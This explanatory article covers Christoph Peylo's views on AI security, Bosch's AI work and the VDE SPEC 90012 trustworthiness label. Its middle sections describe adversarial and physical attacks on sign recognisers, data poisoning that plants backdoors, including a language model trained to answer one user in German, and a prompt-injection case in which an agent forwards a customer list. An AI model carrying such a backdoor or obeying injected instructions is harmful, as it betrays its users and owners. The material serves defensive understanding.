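# Christoph Peylo on the security of AI systems and AI in cybersecurity

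## Peylo's career and the argument that digital trust has to be built

Christoph Peylo is a computer scientist who set up the Bosch Center for Artificial Intelligence in 2017 and later became Chief Cyber Security Officer of Robert Bosch GmbH, the German maker of car components, industrial technology, consumer goods and building technology. His public statements deal with the security of AI products and the use of AI to defend against attacks. On product security, he addresses how a manufacturer can stop an attacker from manipulating a device whose software has learned its behaviour from data, and how a buyer can tell whether the manufacturer has succeeded. He bases his views on both topics on the claim that the manufacturer has to establish digital trust, his term for justified confidence in a digital product, and maintain it for as long as people use the product.

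### From a break-in to Bosch

Peylo studied computer science, computational linguistics and AI. His doctoral thesis at the University of Osnabrück, *Wissen und Wissensvermittlung im Kontext von internetbasierten intelligenten Lehr- und Lernumgebungen* (2002), dealt with intelligent teaching software on the internet, not security.

In Evanta's *Governing Body Spotlight*, a short undated question-and-answer page for a network of security chiefs, Peylo traces his interest in security to an intrusion "more than 20 years ago" that made him angry enough to study the subject systematically. CyberCompare's *Christoph Peylo*, an undated interview, gives more detail. Someone had broken into a system he was responsible for, and Peylo happened to be online and could follow what the intruder was doing. When the intruder wanted to upload a compiler, a program that turns source code into software the machine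 can run, Peylo threw them out, and he and his colleagues set up an entirely new system. The intruder had got in through a vulnerability that Peylo and his colleagues had not patched right away, and he says he has taken updates and patches "very, very seriously" since then.

The incident did little damage, but it illustrates part of the later argument. The discovery of a flaw and a slow response from the people in charge were enough to make the system unsafe, even if nobody had built it badly.

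Peylo joined Deutsche Telekom in 2006 after jobs ranging from software engineer to managing director of a software company, according to IAPP's *Christoph Peylo*, a speaker biography for a 2024 conference on AI governance. He worked at Telekom's laboratories in Berlin and at T-Systems, its arm for corporate customers, and collaborated with security researchers at Ben-Gurion University in Israel. He also ran a Telekom start-up that developed a secure mobile phone on a bare-metal hypervisor, a layer of software that runs directly on the hardware and keeps several operating systems separate. Evanta credits Peylo with founding the start-up, but on the same page Peylo says only that he was its managing director.

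The start-up was probably Trust2Core, which Deutsche Telekom spun off in June 2012. This is a guess based on the matching description, because Telekom's announcement of a secure phone whose core software Trust2Core helped to develop does not name Peylo. The phone illustrates one way of earning trust. Its kernel, the innermost part of the operating system, had just 10,000 lines of code, while ordinary smartphones ran on millions. Telekom argued that nobody can properly test millions of lines or rule out a back door in them, whereas a small kernel leaves few places to hide one. The kernel separated the secure half of the phone from the half on which people installed whatever they liked.

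This kind of inspection does not work well on a neural network, because the network's behaviour depends on many learned numbers that no examiner can read like a program. A company that wants people to trust such a product needs another kind of evidence.

Peylo uses the word "trust" in a narrow technical sense in a patent from the same years. Peylo and Nolan (2019), in *Method and system of data routing through time-variant contextual trust*, describe a network that decides how to route a piece of data partly by determining how confidential it is, and in what way. Telekom first applied for the patent in 2013. A title is limited evidence, but the idea that trust depends on context and changes over time comes back in Peylo's work at Bosch.

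Bosch hired Peylo in 2017 to establish its AI centre. According to Bosch's *Research on artificial intelligence*, the centre opened on 1 January of that year and grew to about 150 people at four sites in Germany, India and the United States, and the company planned to invest some 300 million euros in it by 2021. The centre applied machine learning to sensor data for uses such as automated driving and predicting when a machine will need maintenance. From this position Peylo moved into policy. The European Commission appointed him to its High-Level Expert Group on AI, and he sat on the steering committee of Germany's roadmap for AI standards and on the AI advisory board of Bitkom, the German digital industry association. He also joined the board of managers of the Charter of Trust, a cybersecurity alliance of companies.

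At Bosch, Peylo led a project called Digital Trust, which aimed to ensure that AI products deserve confidence, and then became Chief Cyber Security Officer. The post covers Bosch's infrastructure, products and services. According to Evanta, Peylo also leads the company's AI governance, including compliance with the EU's AI Act. The IAPP biography and a conference listing on Qwoted confirm that Peylo held the security post in 2024, but whether Peylo still holds it in December 2026 is unconfirmed.

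### What Peylo has said in public

The public record is thin for someone with this many roles, and its parts deserve different amounts of weight. The CyberCompare interview is the best evidence of Peylo's views in his own words, though it is a friendly interview by a company that was welcoming him to its advisory board. A set of slides from October 2022 contains the most complete argument, but the connecting steps were left to the speaker. Forum Privatheit's *Vertrauenswürdige Künstliche Intelligenz* (2021), a German report on an online workshop of 25 AI experts in October 2021, paraphrases a talk from Peylo's years at the AI centre. Its wording is therefore the rapporteurs', and they mistakenly call him "Christian" at one point.

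Peylo co-initiated VDE SPEC 90012, a German specification for describing how trustworthy an AI product is, but many people wrote it. Bosch's press releases set out company policy. Both are useful for seeing what became of the ideas, but neither is a safe source for Peylo's personal opinions.

### No natural trust

Peylo's slides, *Digital Trust as new Approach to AI Governance* (2022), are dated 31 October 2022 and bear the name of a quality summit held by the VDE, the German association for electrical engineering. Peylo starts by saying that there is no "natural trust" in the digital world. Trust, he writes, needs "assurance by legitimation or by experience over time", and both need structure. He does not define legitimation, but the obvious reading is that somebody with standing vouches for the product, for example through a certificate or a test against a recognised standard. An example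 of experience over time is owning a make of drill that has never failed.

Peylo argues that a digital product can't simply earn its reputation the way the drill did, because the digital world is under constant development and is "extremely brittle". The slides don't explain the connection, but one can infer it. A good track record is evidence about the product that earned it, and a software update partly changes that product. The record is also weaker evidence where there is an adversary. Ten years without a fault are good evidence of how often a motor burns out, but much weaker evidence of what will happen when an attacker exploits a hole in its software.

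Peylo then argues that trust in the internet of things, the growing number of everyday objects connected to a network, had already suffered before AI was added to them. He cites the verdicts of four well-known figures: "unsecurable" from Chris Inglis, a former deputy director of the US National Security Agency (2010); "indefensible" from Keith Alexander, who directed the same agency (2011); "hopeless" from the cryptographer Ron Rivest (2012); and "lousy IoT security" from the security writer Bruce Schneier (2019).

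These remarks are rather weak evidence. Three of the four were about a decade old by the time of the talk, and all are fragments quoted without context. More importantly, they are experts' judgements that systems were insecure, and surveys or sales figures would be better evidence of whether customers had lost confidence. People do go on buying devices that security experts consider insecure. Peylo also wavers between calling trust "broken" and merely "shaken". A more modest version of the argument still holds, which is that informed people had good reasons for distrust, whatever the public felt.

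Peylo calls legislation and standardisation "formal ways to express expectations of society", and gives several examples. The European Commission had proposed its AI regulation in April 2021, with duties that depend on the level of risk, and was working on a Cyber Resilience Act and revised rules for network security. Germany had given its Federal Office for Information Security a stronger role, including setting standards for cloud-based AI and AI certification. German road traffic law called for accident-prevention systems that take fundamental values into account when they make decisions. On this view, manufacturers should read a regulation as a statement of what their customers and the public want from a product, as well as a list of things they could be fined for.

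Peylo concludes from these premises that digital trust "has to be actively established". He does not say there who should do this, but his conditions point to the maker. The work has to take account of customers' expectations over the product's whole life cycle, and someone has to set out the context and scope of trust individually and openly for each product. Usually only the maker knows the product well enough for that, and only the maker can keep patching it. Going product by product also makes sense, and participants in the 2021 workshop made a similar point when they asked for a relational idea of trust that specifies who trusts whom, in what respect, why, and under what circumstances. For example, a customer can reasonably trust a heating controller to keep the house warm but not with a list of the hours when nobody is home.

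If legitimation means that somebody vouches for the product, a manufacturer vouching for itself gives little assurance unless others can check, because it has an interest in the verdict. Peylo's position on this seems to have changed, or at least shifted in emphasis. In the 2021 talk, as Forum Privatheit paraphrases it, he predicted that self-binding rules and ethical standards could reduce the need for state certification. He also pointed out that existing product liability law and safety regulations did not fit dynamic, adaptive systems, so companies had to work out for themselves how a system that keeps learning could stay within safety standards.

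The ethicist Thilo Hagendorff of the University of Tübingen had given the same workshop several reasons to doubt that voluntary rules would work. Companies face no consequences for departing from their ethics guidelines, and commercial interests conflict with the norms. Some firms publish principles as marketing while their engineers build without them, and AI systems are hard to audit. These objections apply directly to the forecast. They apply less to the position in Peylo's slides a year later, where he puts law first and presents a trust label that could show customers whether a product complies with it. The company still does most of the work, but someone else sets the standard. This version of the argument is stronger, but it depends on how good the standard is and who controls it.

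### The television and the safe

In the CyberCompare interview, Peylo says the half-truth he hears over and over again is that cybersecurity is "simply a new word for IT security". He says anyone who claims this has not understood the context. IT security in the older sense protects computers, networks and the data on them. Peylo objects that one can no longer cleanly separate things that are on a network from things that are not, because an attack can pass through networked things to reach those that are not.

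His example is a smart television in a room with an ordinary safe. The safe has no network connection, so nobody can hack it. The television has a connection and a camera, so an attacker who takes it over can watch the owner enter the combination. From then on, the safe is only as secure as the room it stands in, even though it has no fault to repair. The owner may never have thought the two objects were related.

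Peylo offers this as an illustration and does not cite a case. The thief still has to get into the house, which most remote attackers would not bother to do. The remedy is to patch the television, which is ordinary IT security, and the techniques overlap heavily. But there are more things to protect, and this changes how much a given flaw matters. An engineer who considers only the data stored on the television, which may be a few passwords for film services, will rate a hole in its camera software much lower than one who also considers the room. For a company like Bosch, whose software ends up in brakes and boilers, the assessment has to include the surroundings.

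In the same interview, Peylo connects this to the problem of trust. He says humans are better equipped for dangers they can touch. An unpatched system looks the same as a patched one, and a password on a slip of paper under the keyboard does not feel like an open door. He therefore wants such risks explained to people, and he says cybersecurity starts in software development and includes the system's users. Buyers who cannot see the danger also cannot see when a product is well secured, so its maker has to find some way of showing them. Peylo welcomes AI in everyday products but says it makes their security, resilience and reliability no easier to ensure, though it can also help protect them.

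### Security as a part of trustworthy AI

European policy treats security as part of trustworthy AI, a concept the EU expert group set out in 2019. The concept has seven requirements, including the priority of human action over machine decisions, data protection, non-discrimination and accountability. Peylo summarizes it by saying that AI should be lawful, ethical and robust, where robust "includes security and safety". Security and safety are easy to confuse, particularly in German, where *Sicherheit* covers both. An emergency brake has a safety problem if it fails by itself in heavy rain, and a security problem if a stranger can make it fail.

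Treating security as part of robustness means that a system that obeys the law and treats everyone fairly is still not trustworthy if an outsider can steer it, because an attacker could make it act unlawfully or unfairly. Security alone is not enough either, since a lending program could resist every attack and still discriminate.

One of Peylo's slides suggests another reason for a manufacturer to care. It links "imperfect AI leading to unethical behavior" to "intended unethical behavior" with the words "recognized as", which probably means that people mistake a defect for a decision. If so, an attacker who makes a product behave badly also harms the company, because the public may conclude that the behaviour was intended.

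In the 2021 talk, Peylo called for both the systems and the people who develop them to be trustworthy. By this he meant transparent behaviour that people can follow, so that humans and machines can work together. He also wanted codes of conduct. Bosch already had one, its *AI code of ethics*, announced in February 2020, which calls for AI that is "safe, robust, and explainable" and for humans to keep control over its decisions. The announcement of this company policy quotes Bosch's chief executive at the time, Volkmar Denner, and its technology chief, Michael Bolle, but not Peylo. Two years later, the closing slide of Peylo's talk called for industrial AI to be "safe, secure, robust and explainable". The word "secure" was apparently added to make security explicit, even if "robust" already covers it.

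Peylo told the workshop that Bosch meant to put the code into practice by checking quality criteria at set milestones in a product's development, and by mapping those criteria onto its existing engineering procedures and the code's guidelines. The code describes three arrangements between person and machine. In the first, AI only assists, for instance by helping someone classify objects. In the second, it decides but a human can override it at any time, as a driver can with a parking assistant. The third covers systems such as emergency braking, where nobody can step in while the system is deciding. Engineers set the parameters in advance and check afterwards whether the system stayed within them.

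Human control is least assured in that third arrangement, and security matters most there. A driver may notice that a parking assistant has misjudged a wall and take the wheel. With an emergency brake, the driver has no chance to intervene, and if someone has tampered with what the system perceives or with its training data, the engineers will find out only after the car has braked or failed to brake.

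## How AI models are attacked through their inputs and their training data

Peylo told CyberCompare that AI makes everyday products no easier to secure, but he did not explain why. Part of the answer is in VDE SPEC 90012, *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation* (Hauschke and Hildebrandt, 2022), which defines two attacks that conventional software does not face in the same form. An adversarial attack changes an AI system's input to manipulate its output. Data poisoning means maliciously altering data, or adding false data, for the same purpose. Adversarial attacks usually happen while the product is in use, whereas poisoning mostly happens while its maker is still training the model.

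There appears to be no detailed public statement by Peylo on either attack, and his 2022 slides mention neither.

### Small changes that add up

Higham (2026), a mathematician who co-edited a journal issue on AI in safety-critical systems, gives an example of an adversarial attack. A scan of handwriting reads "A robot may not injure a human being". Changing the scan's pixels in ways people cannot see made a state-of-the-art AI system read "not" as "now".

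The simplest model with this weakness is a linear classifier, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and classifies the input by whether the total is above or below zero. For example, a classifier whose weights average 0.02 in absolute value might give a grey picture of 10,000 pixels, with brightness running from 0 to 1, a score of +1.5 and label it a stop sign. An attacker who knows the weights darkens every pixel that has a positive weight by 0.01 and brightens every pixel that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the score by 0.0002 on average, so 10,000 changes lower it by 2, to -0.5, and the classifier no longer labels the picture a stop sign. An ordinary digital picture stores brightness in 256 steps, so each pixel has changed by only two or three steps.

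Random noise of the same strength would barely change the score, because about half the changes would push it up and half would push it down. If all the weights were equal in size, noise would typically shift the score by about 0.02, a hundredth of the attacker's shift. So a product that works well with a grainy camera may still fail when an attacker chooses the direction of every change.

This argument comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014). They point out that the change to each pixel stays equally small however large the picture is, while the shift in the score grows with the number of pixels. Deep networks are not linear, but they argue that the networks are close enough for the same attack to work, because engineers build them largely from components that respond almost linearly to their input, which makes them easier to train.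 An attacker can then work out whether making each pixel brighter or darker would increase the network's error. With this method, Goodfellow and colleagues made one network misread 89.4% of handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. People could have seen the changes but would still have read the digits easily.

The linear account is probably too simple for deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks were *less* linear in the attacker's direction than in a random one, the opposite of the account's main assumption. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) propose a geometric explanation in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They sampled images that a network confidently assigns to a class such as "cat" and estimated how many independent directions those images vary in. For small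 colour pictures made up of 3,072 numbers, the estimate was about 3,060 directions, while natural pictures of one class varied in only about 10. The network therefore classifies as cats a vast number of images that no person would, and almost any picture is close to one of them. Across 18 networks, those with fewer such directions were harder to fool.

Others attribute the weakness to the way networks store many features in overlapping form. Gorton and Lewis favour this explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), but acknowledge that the field has not agreed on a mechanism. So the calculation, though exact for a linear classifier, is only a rough guide to the network in a car.

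### Road signs, stickers and infrared light

Researchers disagreed for a while about whether adversarial attacks could work on real road signs, because an attacker on the street cannot adjust individual pixels and a car's camera sees a sign from changing distances and angles. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues (2017) designed alterations meant to work despite these changes. A printed poster over a stop sign caused their classifier to misread it as a speed limit sign in all test conditions. Stickers that looked like abstract art also succeeded every time, and stickers that looked like graffiti succeeded in 66.67% of cases.

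These figures made the study famous, but the classifier was an easy target. The researchers had trained it themselves on 17 kinds of American sign and knew fully how it worked, and it was right 91% of the time on ordinary pictures.

Woitschek and Schneider (2023), of the car supplier ZF, removed that last advantage in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Traffic Sign Recognition* by assuming an attacker who sees only the system's final answer. They attacked a much better recogniser, which was more than 99.9% accurate on a standard set of German signs. They tried to make it read a stop sign as a speed limit of 60 and tested each altered sign under 1,000 simulated combinations of angle, colour, size and background. The attack succeeded in 98.2% of them when the attacker had full knowledge of the system, and in 95.8% when the attacker saw only the final answer. Keeping a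 model secret is thus a weak defence. However, the conditions were computer-generated, and these particular signs looked plainly wrong to a human.

In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, presented at the security conference NDSS in February 2026, Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues describe an attack that uses near-infrared light, which many car cameras register but people cannot see. A pattern of this light on a sign can mislead the camera while the sign looks untouched to a passer-by. The equipment cost less than 50 dollars. In a car park, the attack succeeded in 80% to 100% of trials, depending on the goal. In video filmed from a car moving at 10 or 30 km/h, it fooled the models in 79.8% to 99.4% of frames. Higher speeds were too dangerous to test. Zimmer and colleagues used camera sensors of a type common in driving systems, but they used their own recognition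 models rather than those of a car on sale.

They also tested defences. Adversarial training, which means training a model on manipulated pictures with the correct labels, lowered the attack's success in digital tests from about 95% to about 63%. Their own detector did better. It counts the separate shapes in the picture of a sign, since the infrared pattern adds many, and raises an alarm when the count exceeds a threshold. In static scenes it reached an F1-score of 99%, a measure that combines the share of alarms that are justified with the share of attacks caught. From a moving car, where signs are often small and distant, the score fell to 85%, and 25.3% of attacks still got through. The 85% is more relevant to car makers, but even that may be too high, because the researchers apparently set the threshold on the same pictures they used to test the detector.

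### Poison that only works in company

Evtimov and colleagues excluded data poisoning, arguing that anyone who can feed false data into a vehicle already has enough control to do harm directly. That argument is reasonable for data inside the car, but it does not apply to pictures that a manufacturer buys or collects from the internet months before the car exists.

An attacker who poisons training data often wants to plant a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until a trigger appears in its input, such as a mark in the corner of a picture. The usual accuracy test will miss the backdoor because the test pictures do not contain the trigger. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) shows how inspecting the training data can also fail, as can training a trial model on a suspicious batch to see whether anything bad happens.

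In their simplest experiment, they took 500 pictures of the handwritten digits 0 to 4, put a white patch in one corner and labelled them all "7". They trained a small classifier on these together with correctly labelled pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9. When they then put the patch on new pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the classifier called only 9.8% of them a 7. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled pictures of the digits 0 to 4, without the patch, to the training data raised the rate about sixfold, to 60.5%, while the classifier called at most 0.3% of unpatched digits a 7. The poisoned pictures were already harmful without this clean data, since the classifier called patched digits from 0 to 4 a 7 almost every time in both cases.

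An experiment with a language model comes closer to poisoned data that has no effect by itself. Clarke and colleagues instructed a model to answer only in German, had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael, and trained a second copy of the model on the results. The lists contained no German, and the copy still answered in English. When the researchers mixed in 100,000 lists made for other users without the instruction, the copy answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English. Reading the original 5,000 lists or training a trial model on them would not have revealed this behavior.

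Clarke and colleagues explain this as a problem of attribution. In the poisoned examples, the task (continuing lists) and the trigger (the name) always occur together, so the model cannot tell which of them goes with German, and it tends to settle on the task. In ordinary conversation there are no lists to continue, so nothing happens. The clean examples show the same task without the hidden trait, which leaves the name as the explanation. They put this into a formula for the share of the trait that appears when the trigger is present:

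$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}$$

Here $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. The constants $a$ and $c$ represent how hard it is to get the model to link the trait with the task and with the trigger, respectively. With Clarke and colleagues' illustrative values, $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, the 5,000 poisoned examples alone give about 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples gives 0.76. These results are close to the measured 0% and 72%, but the match only weakly supports the theory because nobody derived the constants independently.

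The effect has limits. Unrelated clean data did not produce it in the German experiment, and one of the two language models learned the trait from poison alone once there was enough of it. Both models were small, and the researchers made the poison themselves. But a manufacturer that buys data from several suppliers would naturally check each delivery separately. These experiments show that a delivery can pass such a check and still cause a backdoor in the finished model.

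### Instructions hidden in text

The specification dates from April 2022, before chatbots were in wide use, and its list of terms does not include prompt injection. In this attack, instructions placed in outside material can change what a language model does, because the model receives that material and its owner's instructions as one stream of text. The attack matters most for agents, which can also take actions such as sending e-mail or changing files. If a supplier's document contains a sentence telling the reader to forward the customer list to some address, an agent asked only to summarise the document may forward the list.

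This fits the specification's definition of an adversarial attack only loosely. The attacker does manipulate the output through the input, but needs only a plausible sentence, with no mathematics or invisible changes, and the result is an action instead of a wrong label. Database programmers largely solved a similar problem by sending commands and data separately. Language models have no equally dependable separation, so developers also have to restrict what an agent may do and make it ask a person before it does anything serious.

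### Whether patching is enough

Peylo learned to take patches seriously after a break-in through a known vulnerability that an update would have closed. The equivalent fix for a model that misreads a sign is less clear, because there is no faulty line of code to correct.

One view is that companies should manage these attacks alongside other security threats. Companies already limit access, add safeguards and watch for trouble to manage risks they cannot eliminate. Bosch (2022), in a sales presentation for its AIShield security product, said that the security of AI models "needs to be included in the existing Cybersecurity measures". Maike Massierer of Bosch likewise recommended an AI-specific version of threat and risk analysis, a familiar security engineering tool, at an event reported in OpenChain Project's *Secure AI Systems* (2026).

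The best evidence for this position comes from cars on sale. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested published sticker attacks on four popular car models. The attacks were supposed to hide a sign from the car, but 28 of 30 combinations of car, sign and method had no effect. The original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6%. One likely reason for the difference is that many cars, once they have recognised a sign, keep it in memory until they have driven past. To hide the sign, an attacker has to fool the car every time it tries to recognise it. If a sticker works 80% of the time and the car makes ten independent attempts, the sign stays hidden in only about 11% of approaches. The memory makes the car much harder to fool, even though the recognition model is as vulnerable as before. An infrared filter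 in front of the camera would similarly protect the car against the attack by Zimmer and colleagues without changing the model, but the camera would see less well in the dark.

One argument for separate tests is that retraining, the closest equivalent to a patch, only partly fixes the weakness. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to cut the error rate on manipulated digits from 89.4% to 17.9%, a large improvement but far short of what is expected of a security update. More than a decade later, Salvatore and colleagues find that even the most robust image networks are still far from human perception. Safeguards around the model can also help the attacker. If a car remembers the signs it has recognised, it is harder to make it miss a real sign but easier to make it respond to one that is not there, because a single false recognition is enough. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against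 Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports a 97% success rate for attacks of that kind on commercial systems from two leading car brands, though with only ten drives per scenario, on a sunny afternoon.

The second position is stronger on testing, even if most of the remedies come from ordinary engineering. The study by Wang and colleagues supports it too. The two combinations that worked were completely reliable, though the original paper had reported a success rate below 20% for one of them. Laboratory figures had been far too high for most of the cars and far too low for that combination, and only road tests could show which were wrong in which direction. A supplier therefore needs to drive the finished car past manipulated signs, and repeat the test whenever the model, its training data or the software around it changes.

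## How the specification Peylo initiated rates the security of an AI product

VDE SPEC 90012, which the VDE published in April 2022, grades how trustworthy an AI product is in several respects. The grades run from A to G, like those on the EU's energy label for fridges. They are meant for buyers, few of whom can test a product with manipulated signs or poisoned data themselves.

The specification lists two initiators, Peylo for Bosch and Dirk Slama for the Digital Trust Forum. Andreas Hauschke of the VDE wrote it with Stefanie Hildebrandt, and their colleague Sebastian Hallensleben led the project. Another 17 experts took part, from companies such as BASF, Siemens and SAP, the testing company TÜV Süd, and several universities. They included Thilo Hagendorff, who had told the 2021 workshop why voluntary rules might fail. The AI Ethics Impact Group had published the method in 2020, before the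 project began. Peylo therefore deserves some credit for the specification's existence, but nobody can safely attribute any particular grade or rule in it to him.

Peylo makes his case for the label on one slide of the October 2022 talk. He argues that values such as transparency, privacy and fairness "can be made concrete and tangible", and that customers can then decide how much digital trust they need. He wanted the label for both consumers and business customers. It would address a problem he had raised himself, that people cannot see whether a product is secure. Letting customers decide also makes sense because their needs differ. A hospital may insist on privacy, while a factory may care more about reliability. The slides contain no example of a rated product, though, so the argument depends on what the grades measure.

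### From a value to something an assessor can check

The specification's VCIO model has four levels: values, criteria, indicators and observables. The five values are transparency, accountability, privacy, fairness and reliability. Each value has two to four criteria, and each criterion has one or more indicators, which are questions about the product. There are 53 indicators. The observables are the possible answers, each of which corresponds to a grade.

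For example, one criterion of reliability is robustness by design (R1). Its indicator R1.7 is whether end users know how long they will receive security updates. If the product comes with this information, it gets an A.

The specification covers most of security under reliability, and attacks that extract personal data under privacy, because security is not one of its five values. No logical rule leads from "reliability" to a note in the box. Hauschke and Hildebrandt acknowledge that people have to make value judgements at every level, so the consortium's choice of what counts as evidence of security is open to argument.

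### What earns an A for security

Five of the ten reliability indicators directly concern attacks. R1.2 covers data quality. To earn an A, the maker must document that it examined whether the data were complete and correct, how people labelled them, and whether they suited the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system should work. This examination would probably catch crude poisoning, such as handwritten threes labelled "7", but would probably miss the number lists from which a language model learned to answer one user in German, because nothing in those lists was visibly wrong.

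Two indicators cover the product in use. A product gets an A on R2.1 for continuous monitoring and testing, including integrity checks, across everything the system may encounter. It gets an A on R2.2 for fail-safe measures: redundancy, a fallback such as a safe mode or kill switch, alerts, a log like an aircraft's black box, tamper protection, and a way to restore the system. These are the most solid security indicators because an engineer can look for the features in the product. But a fallback only helps if something triggers it. A manipulated picture can lead the system to give a wrong answer with high confidence, and the system may have no sign that anything is wrong.

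R1.7, on updates, is much weaker. It measures whether the maker tells customers how long it will provide updates, but not whether that is long enough. A maker that announces on the box that updates will stop after six months gets an A, while one that provides them for ten years without telling anybody gets a G. The second maker's customers are safer, and Peylo's own experience of a break-in through an unpatched hole suggests that this matters more than the first maker's honesty.

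R1.6 is the main security indicator. It concerns measures to protect the system's integrity, robustness and security against attacks over its whole life cycle. The grades work as follows:

| Grade | What the maker has to show for R1.6 |
|---|---|
| A | Defined measures, including those taken during training, documented with the product |
| B | Defined measures, documented with the product |
| C | Defined measures, with information available through a set interface |
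| D | Partly defined measures, with information available through a set process |
| G | None of these |

Grades B and C differ only in where the customer finds the documents. None of the grades depends on whether an attack succeeds. A carmaker could defend its sign recogniser with the adversarial training that Zimmer and colleagues tested, and describe this fully in the documents supplied with the car. The recogniser would apparently qualify for an A, even though the researchers' infrared attack still worked more than half the time against this defence.

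The guidance beside the question is more demanding than the grades. It calls for regular reviews and compliance with cybersecurity standards such as ISO/SAE 21434 for road vehicles and IEC 62443 for industrial control systems. A strict assessor could reject measures that fall short of this guidance, while a lenient one could go by the wording of the grades. The rules do not require the assessor to come from outside the company.

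The consortium wrote a tougher indicator, P2.3, for attacks that try to extract data from a system. Makers can get one of its two best grades only if they have analysed the possible attacks, put countermeasures in place and conducted penetration tests, in which testers try to break in. The wording does not require the system to withstand these tests. R1.6 does not require such tests for attacks that manipulate what a system does, which are the more dangerous kind in a car or a machine.

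### How the average hides a bad grade

To combine the grades, an assessor converts each letter to a number, from 0 for A to 6 for G, averages the numbers for a criterion's indicators, rounds the average, and converts it back into a letter. The assessor then combines the criteria's grades in the same way to get the grade for the value.

Suppose a product gets a G, the worst possible grade, for R1.6, which covers protection against attack, and an A for the other seven indicators in R1. The average is 6/8 = 0.75, which rounds to 1, a B. If the product also gets an A for R2, which covers robustness in operation, the average for reliability as a whole is 0.5. The specification rounds this up to 1, so the buyer sees a B for reliability.

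That case is somewhat artificial. An A for R2 requires tamper protection, and a maker that has it could presumably write it down and get at least a D for R1.6. The D is actually more worrying. It scores 3, the average for R1 is 3/8 = 0.375, and with ordinary rounding the product gets an A for reliability. (The text speaks of rounding "to the next integer", which could also mean always rounding up. The result would then be a B.)

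| Grades in R1 (the rest A) | Average for R1 | R1 | Reliability, if R2 is A |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1.6 at D | 0.375 | A | A |
| R1.6 at G | 0.75 | B | B |
| R1.6 and R1.7 both at G | 1.5 | C | B |
| R1.6 at G, if it were a negative anchor | not used | G | D |

The last row shows the effect of a remedy already in the specification, the negative anchor. A product must satisfy such an indicator at least partly, and a G on it gives the whole criterion a G. If R1.6 were a negative anchor, R1 would score 6, and reliability would average 3, a D. But the tables do not mark R1.6 as an anchor. The only anchor they mark is a positive one in the privacy section, where a product that uses no personal data automatically gets an A for protecting such data. A negative anchor would not solve the whole problem either, because it takes effect only at G, and a D for R1.6 would still be hidden by the average.

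Averaging mostly doesn't suit security, because an attacker looks for the weakest point and good grades elsewhere don't make up for it. The specification applies this reasoning in one place. If a product contains several models or data sets, the worst of them determines the grade for each indicator.

Another rule lets the company that builds a product adopt the grades a supplier obtained for its own component "without having to perform a further check". This saves work but causes trouble for products with many suppliers. Clarke and colleagues have since shown that a batch of poisoned data can look harmless alone and create a backdoor once a developer mixes it with clean data, so the finished product needs its own check.

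The best reply to these objections is that the specification describes products and doesn't approve them. Hauschke and Hildebrandt set no minimum, and their grades don't depend on how dangerous the product is, but companies, users and public bodies may set their own minimums. A carmaker buying a camera system can demand an A for R1.6 and also ask for test results. This is a good reply for professional buyers, who can read all 53 answers.

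The label works less well for the consumers Peylo also had in mind. A shopper will probably look at a few letters and has no way of knowing that a D for security went into the A for reliability. The specification is also meant to do more than describe paperwork, since its opening section refers to describing whether a product "can be trusted". Peylo also hoped that the label could show whether a product complies with the AI Act, but it could do so only if somebody decided which grades were good enough for which products.

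### Testing by attack

Bosch itself has offered more direct evidence through AIShield, a security service. The customer provides a model or access to one, and the service looks for weaknesses, reports them and generates a defence. Bosch's sales presentation, *AIShield* (2022), describes this defence as a second model that checks incoming data in parallel and alerts the customer's security monitoring system.

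The presentation describes a pedestrian detector that cost about two million euros to develop. Someone copied it in under two hours, and the copy's accuracy was within 4% of the original's. AIShield's standard product covered poisoning and this kind of theft. Customers who wanted assessments for every type of attack, including the manipulated inputs that fool sign recognisers, had to buy a customised service.

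This is vendor material that does not mention Peylo and gives no figures for how many attacks the defences stop. But the approach produces a record of what happened when somebody attacked the model, which R1.6 lacks. Bosch suggested that customers could submit such records to show compliance with regulations, and the records could also support a grade.

Tests reveal only the weaknesses that the tester looks for, and laboratory results can be badly wrong about a finished car, as the road tests by Wang and colleagues showed. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, count immature evaluation methods among the reasons AI is hard to standardise. That makes the consortium's reliance on documents in 2022 easier to understand. The consortium could still have required a test for the top grade, as P2.3 does, and left the choice of test to the assessor.

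### What became of the European standard

Peylo's slides describe the label as "currently being developed as European standard". Hallensleben, who had led the VDE project, supported the plan and also chaired JTC 21, the joint AI committee of the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC. He was still presenting an "AI Trust Standard & Label" in July 2023, in his slides *Operationalising Trust* (Hallensleben, 2023).

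By December 2026, more than four years after Peylo's talk, the specification had apparently not become a European standard. The project closest to it in subject is an AI trustworthiness framework whose three parts cover logging, transparency and human oversight, according to a list by Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site. The abstract in *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), an entry by the German standards institute DIN, describes requirements and guidance but does not mention the VDE specification or a label. In November 2024 the IEEE Standards Association, part of an international engineering body, announced a joint specification that draws on VDE SPEC 90012 and two other schemes, but the label itself was still to come. The VDE still offers the original version 1.0 on its web page *When Does Artificial Intelligence Earn Trust?*, next to a newer German standard called MISSION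 KI.

That newer standard is the clearest sign of the specification's influence. According to the OECD's catalogue entry *MISSION KI*, it draws on VDE SPEC 90012 and keeps the VCIO model, with grades from A to D. A group including the VDE, the Fraunhofer institute IAIS and PwC Germany developed it with federal funding, and VDE's *Verifiable AI quality* (2025) announced it that November. It is voluntary and meant mainly for start-ups and smaller companies whose AI falls below the AI Act's high-risk threshold.

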